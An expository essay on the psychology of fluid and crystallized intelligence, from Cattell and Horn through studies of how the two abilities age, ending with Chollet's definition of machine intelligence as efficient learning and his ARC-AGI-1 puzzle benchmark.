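# Fluid and crystallized intelligence, and what the distinction implies for measuring AI

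## 1941–1993: Cattell and Horn separate two kinds of intelligence

Psychologists distinguish two broad mental abilities, fluid and crystallized intelligence, to explain how people's scores on mental tests differ. Fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to find relations and to solve problems one has not learned a method for. Crystallized intelligence (Gc) is the knowledge and procedures a person has learned, and the ability to apply them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms in print in 1943, and he and his student John Horn developed the theory in the 1960s.

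Horn (1967), in *Intelligence*, illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and are wearing one shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can write x for the number of one-legged patients, who wear x shoes. Half of the other 100 − x patients wear two shoes each, which adds 100 − x shoes, for a total of 100. Horn also imagined a boy too young to have learned algebra. The boy notices that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, because half wear two and half wear none. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so he concludes that the answer must be 100.

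The algebra uses crystallized intelligence, while the boy's shortcut uses fluid intelligence. The same puzzle can therefore measure either one, depending partly on what the solver already knows. Test designers try to choose material that mainly measures one of them. Tests of Gf use problems that need little prior knowledge, such as continuing a series of numbers. The best known is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern of figures. Tests of Gc typically cover the meanings of words or general information.

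### Hebb's patients and Cattell's terms

Some of the first evidence for the distinction came from brain surgery. Between 1937 and 1939, the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute after surgeons removed parts of their frontal or temporal lobes to stop epileptic seizures. The standard IQ test of the time often showed no loss. One man's score rose from 83 to 94 after an operation on both frontal lobes. Another patient, R.M., who had lost tissue from the right temporal lobe, scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, and he failed one non-verbal test completely. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) traces how Hebb came to regard a single intelligence score as useless for such patients.

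The effects of brain damage also depended on age. Damage at birth held back both verbal and non-verbal abilities, whereas damage in adulthood could leave vocabulary high while other abilities fell. Hebb inferred that developing a skill requires an intellectual power that isn't needed to keep it. He called this power "intelligence A" and linked it to the maturation of the nervous system. He used "intelligence B" for the lasting changes it produces in how a person sees and approaches things, which amount to a store of solutions to common problems.

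Cattell, by contrast, wanted a single measure of general ability that did not depend on schooling, language or social status. He and Hebb talked in Evanston, Illinois, on the evening of 4 September 1941, and both gave papers there the next day at the meeting of the American Psychological Association. On 22 September Cattell sent Hebb two draft pages that introduced "fluid" and "crystallized" ability. Hebb replied, "It duplicates my own, in other wording". After some uncomfortable letters, Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of the theory, and his 1943 paper acknowledges this.

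In that paper Cattell defined fluid ability as a general ability to perceive relations between any elements, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". People first acquire these habits through fluid ability but no longer need it to use them. In his draft Cattell had compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living organism once reached.

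Brown concludes from the letters that Cattell adopted Hebb's idea and renamed it, and proposes calling it the Hebb–Cattell theory. The letters are hard to read any other way on the central claim, that a fading ability leaves behind lasting skills. Cattell later maintained that he and Hebb had reached the idea independently, "Hebb through physiology, I through factor analysis", but the psychologist John Carroll searched Cattell's earlier publications and found no trace of the theory before 1943. Hebb did credit Cattell with one substantial addition, the link between fluid ability and the general factor that earlier psychologists had found in test scores. Horn added that Hebb's intelligence A was a physiological potential that no test of behaviour could measure, whereas Gf and Gc could each be measured with specific tests.

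### How factor analysis separates the two

That general factor goes back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Spearman attributed the tendency to a single general factor, g. The method that grew out of this work, factor analysis, explains the correlations among many test scores by a few underlying variables, called factors. Suppose several hundred people take four tests and their scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented):

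| | Matrices | Number series | Vocabulary | General information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number series | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Vocabulary | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| General information | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

All the correlations in the table are positive, as Spearman would expect, but a single factor cannot produce them. If it could, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. The correlation between matrices and number series times the correlation between vocabulary and information would then equal the correlation between matrices and vocabulary times the correlation between number series and information, because both products contain the same four loadings. In the table, the first product is 0.41 and the second is 0.10.

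Two factors fit the correlations exactly if matrices and number series each load 0.8 on one factor, vocabulary and information each load 0.8 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Tests of the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests of different factors at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The tests can therefore form two distinct clusters even though the factors behind them are correlated.

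An analyst may then explain the correlation of 0.5 between Gf and Gc by placing g above both factors. The loadings of Gf and Gc on g must multiply to 0.5, but four tests are too few to determine each loading. Both could be about 0.71, or Gf's could be 1.0 and Gc's 0.5. With more tests and at least three broad factors, the loadings can be calculated. This matters a good deal because a loading of 1.0 for Gf would mean that fluid intelligence and general intelligence are the same thing.

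Cattell first tested the theory this way in 1963. He analysed the scores of 277 seventh and eighth graders on traditional intelligence tests and on "culture-fair" tests, which he had designed to depend as little as possible on upbringing. He found two general factors, one matching the traditional tests and the other the culture-fair ones. The factors should have been hard to separate in schoolchildren, because Cattell held that fluid ability dominates all test performance in childhood and that the two abilities diverge only later.

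Horn and Cattell followed in 1966 with a study in which 297 people took a broader set of ability tests and some personality measures. In *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, Schneider (2025) dropped the personality measures and reanalysed the remaining correlations with modern methods. When Schneider extracted two factors, they looked like Gf and Gc. But a technique that Horn devised, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data, suggested four or perhaps five. With three factors, speed separates from the other two. With four, visual processing also separates from Gf, and with five, speed itself divides.

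In a summary of the theory, Horn described Gc as a mark of acculturation, the degree to which a person has absorbed a culture. He described Gf as reflecting the condition of the nervous system and incidental learning, and it declined more than Gc with brain damage and ageing. Since Gf partly reflected incidental learning, it was not wholly innate even on Horn's account.

### Investment theory

Cattell proposed investment theory to explain why the two abilities correlate even though they are distinct. In this theory, people build crystallized intelligence by applying fluid intelligence to what they have the chance to learn. A child begins with one general ability to perceive relations. How fast the child then learns to read, calculate or reason abstractly depends on this ability, as well as on motivation and good teaching. For example, people learn most new words by inferring their meaning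 from context, so an adult's score on a vocabulary test partly reflects how well they reasoned as a child.

Kvist and Gustafsson (2007) drew a testable prediction from this in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*. If everyone in a group has had similar chances to learn, differences in Gf should affect every kind of acquired skill, so Gf and g should coincide. In a group whose members have had very different chances, the match should be weaker, because a low vocabulary score may mean only that the person grew up speaking another language.

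Kvist and Gustafsson tested the prediction on 3,570 people aged 18 to 60, mostly men, whom Swedish employment offices had assessed for vocational training. The battery had 17 tests, including Raven's matrices, number series, reading, antonyms, spatial puzzles and perceptual speed, though nobody took all of them. They grouped people by where they had gone to school: Sweden, other European or Western countries, or elsewhere, chiefly the Middle East and North Africa. The last column below is the product of the two loadings, which is the correlation between Gf and Gc that the model implies.

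| Group | Loading of Gf on g | Loading of Gc on g | Implied Gf–Gc correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Schooled in Sweden | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| European immigrants | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Non-European immigrants | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The loading of Gf was statistically indistinguishable from 1 within each group but clearly lower in the pooled sample. The average scores fit the same explanation. Non-European immigrants scored 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on Gc but only 0.4 below on Gf, as one would expect if they had lacked the chance to learn Swedish words rather than the ability to reason.

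This is good evidence that unequal opportunity distorts the relation between Gf and g. It is weaker evidence for investment itself, because each person was tested at only one point in life, so the correlations cannot show which ability built the other. Studies that follow people over time can test this better, and their results have mostly contradicted Cattell. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, call a 2004 study by Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle perhaps the most thorough such study. Ferrer and McArdle asked whether people invest fluid ability in crystallized abilities and concluded that "the answer seems to be negative".

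Twin studies raise a further difficulty. If Gf is largely inherited and Gc is Gf plus the effects of differences in education, then Gc should be less heritable, meaning that genetic differences should explain less of the variation among people. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, pooled 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants and found that in adults, the tests that depended most on culture tended to be the most heritable. In children they found no significant relation. They suggest that able people increasingly seek out stimulating surroundings, which add more to their knowledge than to their reasoning, and that heritability estimates count this effect as genetic. Learning would still build on ability in that case, but the environment would matter much more than Cattell allowed.

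### Carroll's synthesis and the dispute over g

By the early 1990s Horn had expanded the original pair to nine or ten broad abilities, adding visual and auditory processing, speed and several kinds of memory. In 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of 461 data sets from decades of factor-analytic research and arrived at a similar list. He arranged abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about ten broad abilities including Gf and Gc in the middle, and g at the top. The two schemes were similar enough for psychologists to merge them as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which the makers of many current IQ tests rely on.

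After the merger, Carroll and Horn still disagreed about g. Carroll thought the evidence for it was strong. Horn held that g was only a blend of the broad abilities, and that its make-up changed with the tests a researcher chose. Carroll granted that the g of any data set depends on the abilities beneath it, and later work by Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee partly supports Horn. They found that knowledge tests had the highest g loadings when a battery contained several of them, but not when it contained only one. But Wendy Johnson and colleagues found in 2004 that estimates of g from three different batteries correlated perfectly.

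In the 1980s, Jan-Eric Gustafsson proposed that g is simply Gf, which would let researchers identify g by its content, whatever else is in the battery. Horn rejected this, and in his analyses Carroll found the two to be close but not identical. Kvist and Gustafsson suspect that Carroll missed the identity because he pooled people from kindergarten age to adulthood, whose time to learn had varied widely. Cattell, whom readers often place on Horn's side, did not object to a general factor and devised investment theory partly to explain why Gf lay so close to it.

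Other researchers doubt the division itself. In 2005 Johnson and Thomas Bouchard fitted three models to a very large battery of tests. The best fit came from Philip Vernon's older model, which groups abilities into verbal-educational and spatial-mechanical. But in their improved version of Vernon's model, g correlated at 0.99 with a factor made up mainly of complex spatial and reasoning tests.

### Three objections

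Cattell tried to build a culture-free test, but critics say no such test exists. His own early results suggest the critics are right. In 1941 he and two colleagues listed cultural background and familiarity with testing among seven influences on scores. When they compared American-born with immigrant children, another researcher's test was less affected by culture than Cattell's. In the Swedish data, the non-European group averaged 43.8 out of 60 on Raven's matrices, compared with 48.6 for those schooled in Sweden. Brown recounts that Cattell also used intelligence testing to support his lifelong beliefs in eugenics and racial segregation.

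Defenders of the distinction can concede the point and say that tests depend on culture to different degrees. Kan and colleagues measure this by the share of questions that translators had to change when they adapted the Wechsler adult test, a standard IQ test, for 13 countries. It was 35% for vocabulary and 22% for general information, but 1% for copying patterns with blocks. This difference is large, and it is all the theory requires. But it doesn't justify treating a fluid score as raw ability when comparing people with very different experience of such puzzles.

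A second objection is the Flynn effect, the large rise in test scores from one generation to the next during the twentieth century, especially on fluid tests such as Raven's. Genes do not change that quickly, so something in the environment must raise fluid scores. Kvist and Gustafsson accept that this conflicts with Cattell's view of Gf as biologically fixed, and they also cite effects of schooling. The Flynn effect is weaker evidence against the statistical distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence, because factor analysis describes how people tested at about the same time differ from one another. If everyone's score rose by ten points, every correlation would stay the same.

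The last objection is the most awkward for anyone who equates Gf with g. In the Wechsler batteries, vocabulary and general information usually correlate most strongly with g, whereas reasoning tests should if Gf and g are the same. Kan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between how much a subtest depends on culture and how much of its variation it shares with g. Part of the reply is that the Wechsler batteries they examined contain few good tests of fluid reasoning. Another part is that each reasoning test also measures skills specific to that test, such as skill at matrices, which weakens its correlation with g. A Gf factor drawn from several reasoning tests leaves those specific skills out. Sarraf and colleagues think this reply is insufficient and propose two general factors, one tied to reasoning and a weaker one tied to knowledge.

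The choice of statistical model also affects which tests appear to measure g best. When Kvist and Gustafsson used a single-factor model, the antonyms test loaded 0.72 on the factor and one of the number-series tests 0.51, but the model fitted the data badly. In a better-fitting model with four factors, the loadings on g were 0.61 for antonyms and 0.80 for number series. Researchers have most often estimated g by the simpler method, and if the Swedish result is typical, much of what they have published about general intelligence is really about Gc.

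## 1967–2012: how the two abilities age, and Mauboussin's account of skill

Cattell expected fluid ability (Gf) to decline in adulthood while crystallized ability (Gc) held up. Horn and Cattell (1967) tested this in *Age differences in fluid and crystallized intelligence* by comparing people of different ages. On average, the younger adults did better on Gf and the older adults did better on Gc. A test that mixes the two can hide both trends, because the gains in Gc offset the losses in Gf.

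Later studies show the same general pattern. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook *Stability or Change?*, Gf starts to decline in the twenties and thirties. The decline is slow until about 75 and then speeds up, while vocabulary and other measures of Gc rise into old age. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019) report that age correlates at roughly −0.4 to −0.6 with abstract reasoning, spatial ability, memory for events and processing speed. These are large effects, but a correlation of −0.5 means age accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores, so many people in their sixties outscore people in their twenties.

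### Following the same people

Those correlations come from cross-sectional studies, which test people of different ages at about the same time. In such studies, a difference between generations can look like an effect of ageing. Suppose that the Flynn effect raises average scores on a reasoning test by 3 points a decade, and that nobody's reasoning changes after the age of 20. 70-year-olds would still average 15 points below 20-year-olds, because their generation scored lower at 20. Cross-sectional studies can also understate how much vocabulary, a part of Gc, grows during adult life if older people had fewer years of school than younger people.

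A longitudinal study avoids this problem by testing the same people repeatedly. The psychologist K. Warner Schaie began the best-known one, the Seattle Longitudinal Study, in 1956. According to Macmillan's *Exploring Intelligence (and Wisdom)*, word fluency in Seattle fell after the late forties, while vocabulary stayed stable into the sixties. In the fluency test, people name as many words as they can that start with a given letter within a time limit. This also depends on vocabulary, so it is not a pure measure of Gf. Overall, abilities peaked in the fifties, about thirty years later than the usual estimate for Gf.

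Schaie went further and wrote that decline before 60 is "almost inevitably a symptom or precursor of pathological age changes" (quoted in Macmillan's *The Aging Brain*). Tucker-Drob and colleagues disagree, describing a steady decline that begins by middle adulthood in people with no diagnosed disease. Part of the disagreement probably comes from a bias in longitudinal studies. People do better on a test they have taken before, and those whose health or memory is failing are the most likely to drop out, so ageing looks milder than it is. The age at which Gf begins to fall is therefore uncertain, but researchers don't seriously dispute that it falls earlier than Gc.

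Even two accurate curves would be a simplification. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When does cognitive functioning peak?*, combined the scores of 48,537 people who took tests online with the published norms of standard IQ and memory tests. Most earlier researchers had compared broad age groups or tested only a few ages, which can blur the timing of a peak. The peaks turned out to be scattered across adult life:

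| Ability | Approximate peak |
|---|---|
| Processing speed | 18 to 19 |
| Short-term memory | 25 |
| Some abstract reasoning | Early adulthood, with decline from the thirties |
| Reading other people's emotions | Forties to fifties |
| Vocabulary and general information | Forties or later |

The first, second and fourth rows follow the Association for Psychological Science's *Older Workers Possess Unique Cognitive Strengths*, and the others follow a summary by psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman. Hartshorne and Germine concluded that there may be no age at which people are at their best on most cognitive tasks (quoted in MinnPost, 2015). Their conclusion fits Horn's later list of nine or ten broad abilities better than it fits the original pair.

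The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) published a reader's objection on his blog that the kind of person who takes part online may change with age. If 70-year-olds who play test games on the internet are unusually sharp for their age, the online scores will hide some of the decline. The norms of the standard tests help with this, since publishers try to recruit representative samples. But the norms also compare different generations, so they don't solve the cross-sectional problem.

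### Mauboussin's arc of skill

In *The Success Equation*, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin (2012) used the two abilities to explain how skill rises and falls over a career. The book is mainly about separating skill from luck in business, sport and investing. Age matters because a good record predicts good results only while the skill behind it lasts. Mauboussin writes that skill "tends to follow an arc", improving, peaking and then declining.

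Mauboussin opens his chapter on the subject with the baseball player Jayson Werth. In December 2010, at 31 and after one of his best seasons, Werth signed a seven-year, $126 million contract with the Washington Nationals. The team would be paying him until he was 38, which is late for an athlete because physical skill depends on a body that peaks early. Muscle strength is greatest at about 25, although it declines only slowly until 50, according to the Psychonomic Society's *The early shining bird flies longer*. In a lecture based on the book, Mauboussin plotted the ages of Grand Slam tennis champions from 1968 to 2014, which ranged from 17 to 37.

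Skill in thinking rises and falls over a longer period, because one of its components grows while the other shrinks. According to *Success Equation* (2018), a reader's notes on the book, Gf peaks at about 20 and then declines steadily, Gc tends to improve with age, and the quality of decisions drops sharply at around 70. The balance between the two abilities differs by field. Young people have dominated mathematics, physics and poetry, while older people tend to do better in history, biology and novel writing.

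Mauboussin also thinks that older people make less effort. In Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin, Interview No. 4*, the interviewer noted that the median age of American presidents is 54 and doubted that extra knowledge could make up for lost Gf when a problem has no precedent. Mauboussin answered that older people have the knowledge to decide well but become "cognitively lazy" and fall back on rules of thumb that used to work. His remedy is to have colleagues check the options and likely consequences. This only partly meets the objection, because colleagues can correct a lazy habit fairly easily, but if the leader can no longer work through an unfamiliar problem, the colleagues will have to do the reasoning.

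In Mauboussin's view, people can develop good intuition in stable activities, such as chess and many sports, but not where conditions keep changing. Rules of thumb are therefore safe only in stable activities, and the same experience may help a great deal in one job and little in another.

### How two curves make one peak

In an invented example, Gf starts at 100 at age 20 and falls by 10 points a decade. Gc starts at 40 and rises quickly at first, then more slowly. The last three columns give performance in three jobs, calculated as a weighted average of Gf and Gc.

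| Age | Gf | Gc | Equal weights | Novel work (two-thirds Gf) | Experienced work (two-thirds Gc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 30 | 90 | 62 | 76 | **81** | 71 |
| 40 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| 50 | 70 | 90 | **80** | 77 | 83 |
| 60 | 60 | 96 | 78 | 72 | **84** |
| 70 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 67 | 83 |

With equal weights, performance improves as long as Gc gains more than the 10 points that Gf loses each decade. Gc gains 12 points between 40 and 50 but only 6 in the next decade, so performance peaks at 50. In the novel job, each point of Gf counts double, so performance improves only if Gc gains more than 20 points a decade, which it does only before 30. In the experienced job, a gain of more than 5 points is enough, which moves the peak to 60.

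The midlife peak depends on the slowing growth of Gc. If Gc rose by the same amount every decade while Gf fell steadily, their sum would be a straight line, and performance would go up or down for life. It is plausible that the growth of Gc slows, since a person usually learns less in the tenth year of a job than in the first. A decline in Gf that speeds up with age could also produce a midlife peak.

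The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because one can put the peak almost anywhere between 20 and 70 by choosing the weights. Slides by Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2007), for *The Age of Reason*, list peaks from other research: about 29 in baseball, 30 for mathematicians, theoretical physicists and lyric poets, the mid-thirties for chess players and the early forties for autocratic rulers. Once the peaks are known, it is easy to say that poetry needs more Gf than ruling a country does. To test the account, researchers would have to first measure how much each field relies on Gf and Gc, and then predict its peak.

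### The age of 53

Mauboussin bases the combined curve on research by the economists Sumit Agarwal, John Driscoll, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. He credits their work for a chart in his lecture in which Gf falls, Gc rises and performance peaks in between, and he lists their paper in the book's bibliography. In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) conclude that the young and the old make the most financial mistakes and that people do best at 53.

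Economists studied ordinary customers in ten financial markets, including those for credit cards and home-equity loans. Middle-aged adults borrowed at lower interest rates and paid fewer fees than younger or older ones, and observable differences in credit risk did not explain the pattern. Because fees and high rates cost people money, this is better evidence about everyday decisions than puzzle scores would be.

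The study of borrowers by Agarwal and colleagues is weaker evidence for the two curves. The economists observed what borrowers paid but didn't test their Gf or Gc, so some other change in midlife could produce the same peak. In a 2007 version of the paper, they also warned that their cross-sectional data mix the effects of age with differences between generations. People who were 53 at the time may have handled credit well partly because of when they were born. Avoiding late fees is also a different skill from managing a fund or running a company, and Mauboussin writes mostly about people who do that kind of work.

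### Later tests of the argument

The peak comes slightly later in a broader composite. In *Humans peak in midlife*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2025) observed that career success tends to peak between 55 and 60, long after Gf. They gathered existing studies of 16 psychological traits, including reasoning, memory span, knowledge, emotional intelligence and the main personality traits. They put the results on a common scale, weighted the traits by importance and added them up. In *Worried about turning 60?* (2025), Gignac reports that overall functioning peaks between 55 and 60 for many people.

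The match with career success depends on the choice of traits and weights. Several of the 16 traits peak late in life, and adding one of them to the invented example above would move the peak later without any change in Gf or Gc. Seniority may also delay career success, since promotions and pay accumulate over decades whether or not the person is still improving. PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* notes as further limits that most of the data are cross-sectional and most of the participants came from Western, industrialised countries.

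Longitudinal evidence raises a harder problem for Mauboussin's account, which suggests that a person's growing knowledge makes up for their fading reasoning. The average curves do not establish this, because the people who gain knowledge might not be the ones who lose reasoning. *A strong dependency between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities* (Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2022) used two large longitudinal studies to compare each person's change in Gf with their change in Gc. The two changes were strongly correlated, with people who lost more Gf tending to gain less Gc or even lose some.

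Suppose that over ten years one woman loses 4 points of Gf and gains 16 of Gc, while another loses 16 and gains 4. On average they lose 10 points of Gf and gain 10 of Gc, so if performance weights the two equally, their average performance stays level, even though the first woman has improved by 6 points and the second has declined by 6. An average peak at 53 can therefore be accurate but still poorly predict when a particular person will peak. Ulman Lindenberger, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge* that the findings "call for a revision of textbook knowledge".

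The correlation does not show why the two change together. Gf may help people keep learning, as investment theory holds, or general ageing of the brain may affect both. Research on specialist knowledge gives the first explanation some support. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman tested adults on many subjects, and Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* describes three science tests on which older adults did worse. Scores on those three were also the most closely related to Gf. Physics and chemistry may be harder to learn as reasoning slows, although older adults may also have studied less science at school.

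Nemanja Vaci and colleagues found a similar dependence in 2019, when they tracked chess players through their careers. Intelligence and practice both helped players gain skill and keep it, and each increased the benefit of the other. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. In a weighted average like the one above, though, an extra point of Gc adds the same amount to performance whatever a person's Gf. The chess results suggest that a realistic model would let the growth of Gc depend on Gf.

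## 2019: Chollet defines machine intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently an AI system learns, because developers can give it almost any level of skill. Someone who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person has only so many years to learn it, but the same inference fails for machines. Chollet likened efficient learning to fluid intelligence (Gf) and published a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, to test it.

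### How developers buy skill

Developers can give a program skill at a task by building in knowledge of how to do it. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out how to solve them and put his method into the program, so its answers reflected his reasoning.

The other way is to supply more training data. Chollet imagined a program that stores every situation it has encountered with the right move, and looks up the closest match for each new one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game while hardly generalizing. His real example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

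These cases show that skill at a known task doesn't establish intelligence, but they don't show that a system trained on vast data must generalize poorly. Chollet allowed that later methods based on deep learning might do better. He proposed testing a system on tasks that neither it nor its developers had seen.

### What Chollet takes from Cattell, Horn and Carroll

Chollet found two ideas running through earlier definitions of AI, skill at particular tasks and the ability to learn new ones. He matched them to crystallized intelligence (Gc) and Gf. He also borrowed the three layers of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model:

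| Layer | Matching form of generalization | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow skills | Local: new cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad abilities | Broad: unforeseen situations within one domain | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| General factor (g) | Extreme: entirely new kinds of task | So far, only humans and perhaps other animals |

The match is an analogy, because Chollet did no factor analysis, and correlations among people's test scores do not show that the layers differ in how far a skill generalizes. He borrowed the use of many varied tasks that are new to the test-taker from test design, along with its usual standards of reliability, validity, standardization and freedom from bias.

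Chollet left out the list of broad abilities because psychologists still dispute it and it may apply only to humans. He also left out crystallized abilities such as reading and writing, reasoning that a system that learns efficiently will easily acquire them. This resembles Cattell's investment theory, which studies of people over time have mostly contradicted. Those studies are less of a problem for Chollet than for Cattell, because Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, whereas psychologists measure Gf with reasoning tests and then have to find out whether it helps people learn. His definition is therefore broader than Gf, and he says it also includes memory.

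### The formula

In plain English, Chollet calls intelligence "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided that the tasks are valuable and require adaptation. Priors are what the system knows before it meets the task. With the subscripts removed, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ ( p × GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
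| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | The value the evaluator places on reaching that level |
| Σ | A sum over every course of training that brings the system to θ |
| p | The probability of each course of training |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: how far the solution goes beyond what the training required, from 0 to 1 |
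| P | Priors: the share of the solution the system has at the start, from 0 to 1 |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information that training offers the system |

The evaluator has to choose the tasks and their values, so nobody can be intelligent in an absolute sense. Chollet recommends tasks that matter to humans, and points out that humans are specialized too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

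To put GD, P and E on one scale, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S given K) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with K to draw on. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, K the system at the start, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Then:

P = [H(S) − H(S given K)] ÷ H(S)

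GD = H(S given R and K) ÷ H(S)

At each step of training, the new data can shorten the program still needed to produce S by up to some amount. E is the sum of these possible reductions, divided by H(S). Chollet's text describes GD as the share of the solution that R and K explain, but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained, which fits the name "generalization difficulty".

He illustrates GD with points on a line. The point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short program, "true if the number is above zero", fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. GD is high when the shortest program that worked in training needs many changes to work afterwards.

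### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 400 of those bits, so P is 0.4. Even with R, 500 bits would still be missing, so GD is 0.5. The training has five examples, each containing a different 120 of the 600 bits the systems lack.

The quick system learns everything in one pass, so E is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. The slow system learns only 20 bits each time it sees an example, so it needs six passes. On the first pass, each example contains 120 bits that the system hasn't learned, then 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on later passes. That adds up to 420 bits per example and 2,100 in all, so E is 2.1. A third system has the whole solution built in from the start.

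| System | GD | P | E | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Solution built in | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three solve the task equally well. If the other terms are the same, the quick learner is two and a half times as intelligent as the slow one on this task, and the third system has no intelligence.

Chollet intended the zero, but his definition also leads to an odd result. Someone who already knows algebra gets less credit than a beginner for solving an algebra problem, because they start with more of the solution. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, that knowledge would count towards the person's intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet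 offers the definition as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

No general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given output, because it would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on H. But P and E depend on differences between such lengths, and when both lengths are overestimates, the difference can be too large or too small.

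This is even harder for a language model, because everything it learned from its training text is part of K when it is given a new task. To calculate P, one would need to find the shortest program that produces the solution using the model's billions of learned numbers. Chollet suggested that researchers could use a "computable approximation" of the formula as a target when building AI systems. He expected an approximation of GD alone to become available as researchers made progress on programs that solve his puzzles.

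### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet called the puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and their format resembles Raven's matrices. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then sees a new input grid and has to build the output, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Under the 2019 rules, test-takers had three attempts and had to get every cell right.

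In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose in the first pair the red shape starts above the blue one, with three empty rows between them, and ends up resting on it. The rule "move red down three rows" would explain this. In the second pair, red starts five columns to the left of blue and ends up against its left side, so that rule fails. "Move red towards blue until they touch" explains both pairs. If red is below blue in the test grid, the answer is the same grid with red moved up until it touches blue.

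To see this, a person has to treat patches of colour as objects and understand contact. Chollet tried to use only knowledge of this kind, which he took from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions people are born with. It covers four areas:

- **Objects** hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by touching.
- **Goals** explain the behaviour of some things, such as an animal chasing another.
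- **Numbers**, if small, can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Basic geometry** includes distance, direction, and being inside or outside something.

ARC's tasks contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled which assumptions are innate, and that the tasks may not capture them correctly.

The 2019 version had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 in a public evaluation set and 200 that Chollet kept private so that developers could not write the answers into their programs, as Evans had. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task, so the tasks are solvable, but this is little evidence of how a typical person would do.

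### What the test controls

| Part of the formula | What ARC-AGI-1 controls | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (θ) | The whole answer must be correct | Partial understanding |
| Value (ω) | Every task counts equally | Whether success predicts anything outside the test |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | The private tasks are new to developers | How difficult each task is in this sense |
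| Experience (E) | Everyone sees the same demonstrations | Earlier practice on similar puzzles |
| Priors (P) | The tasks are meant to need only Core Knowledge | What else the test-taker knows |

The ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, which measures skill. It indicates efficient learning only if the test-takers began with similar knowledge and practice. Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Taken literally, this excludes language models, whose training text may include the public ARC tasks and discussions of how to solve them.

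*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, treats the demonstrations as the experience and the hidden rule as the skill. This covers the test itself but leaves out everything the model learned beforehand, which the formula would count under P.

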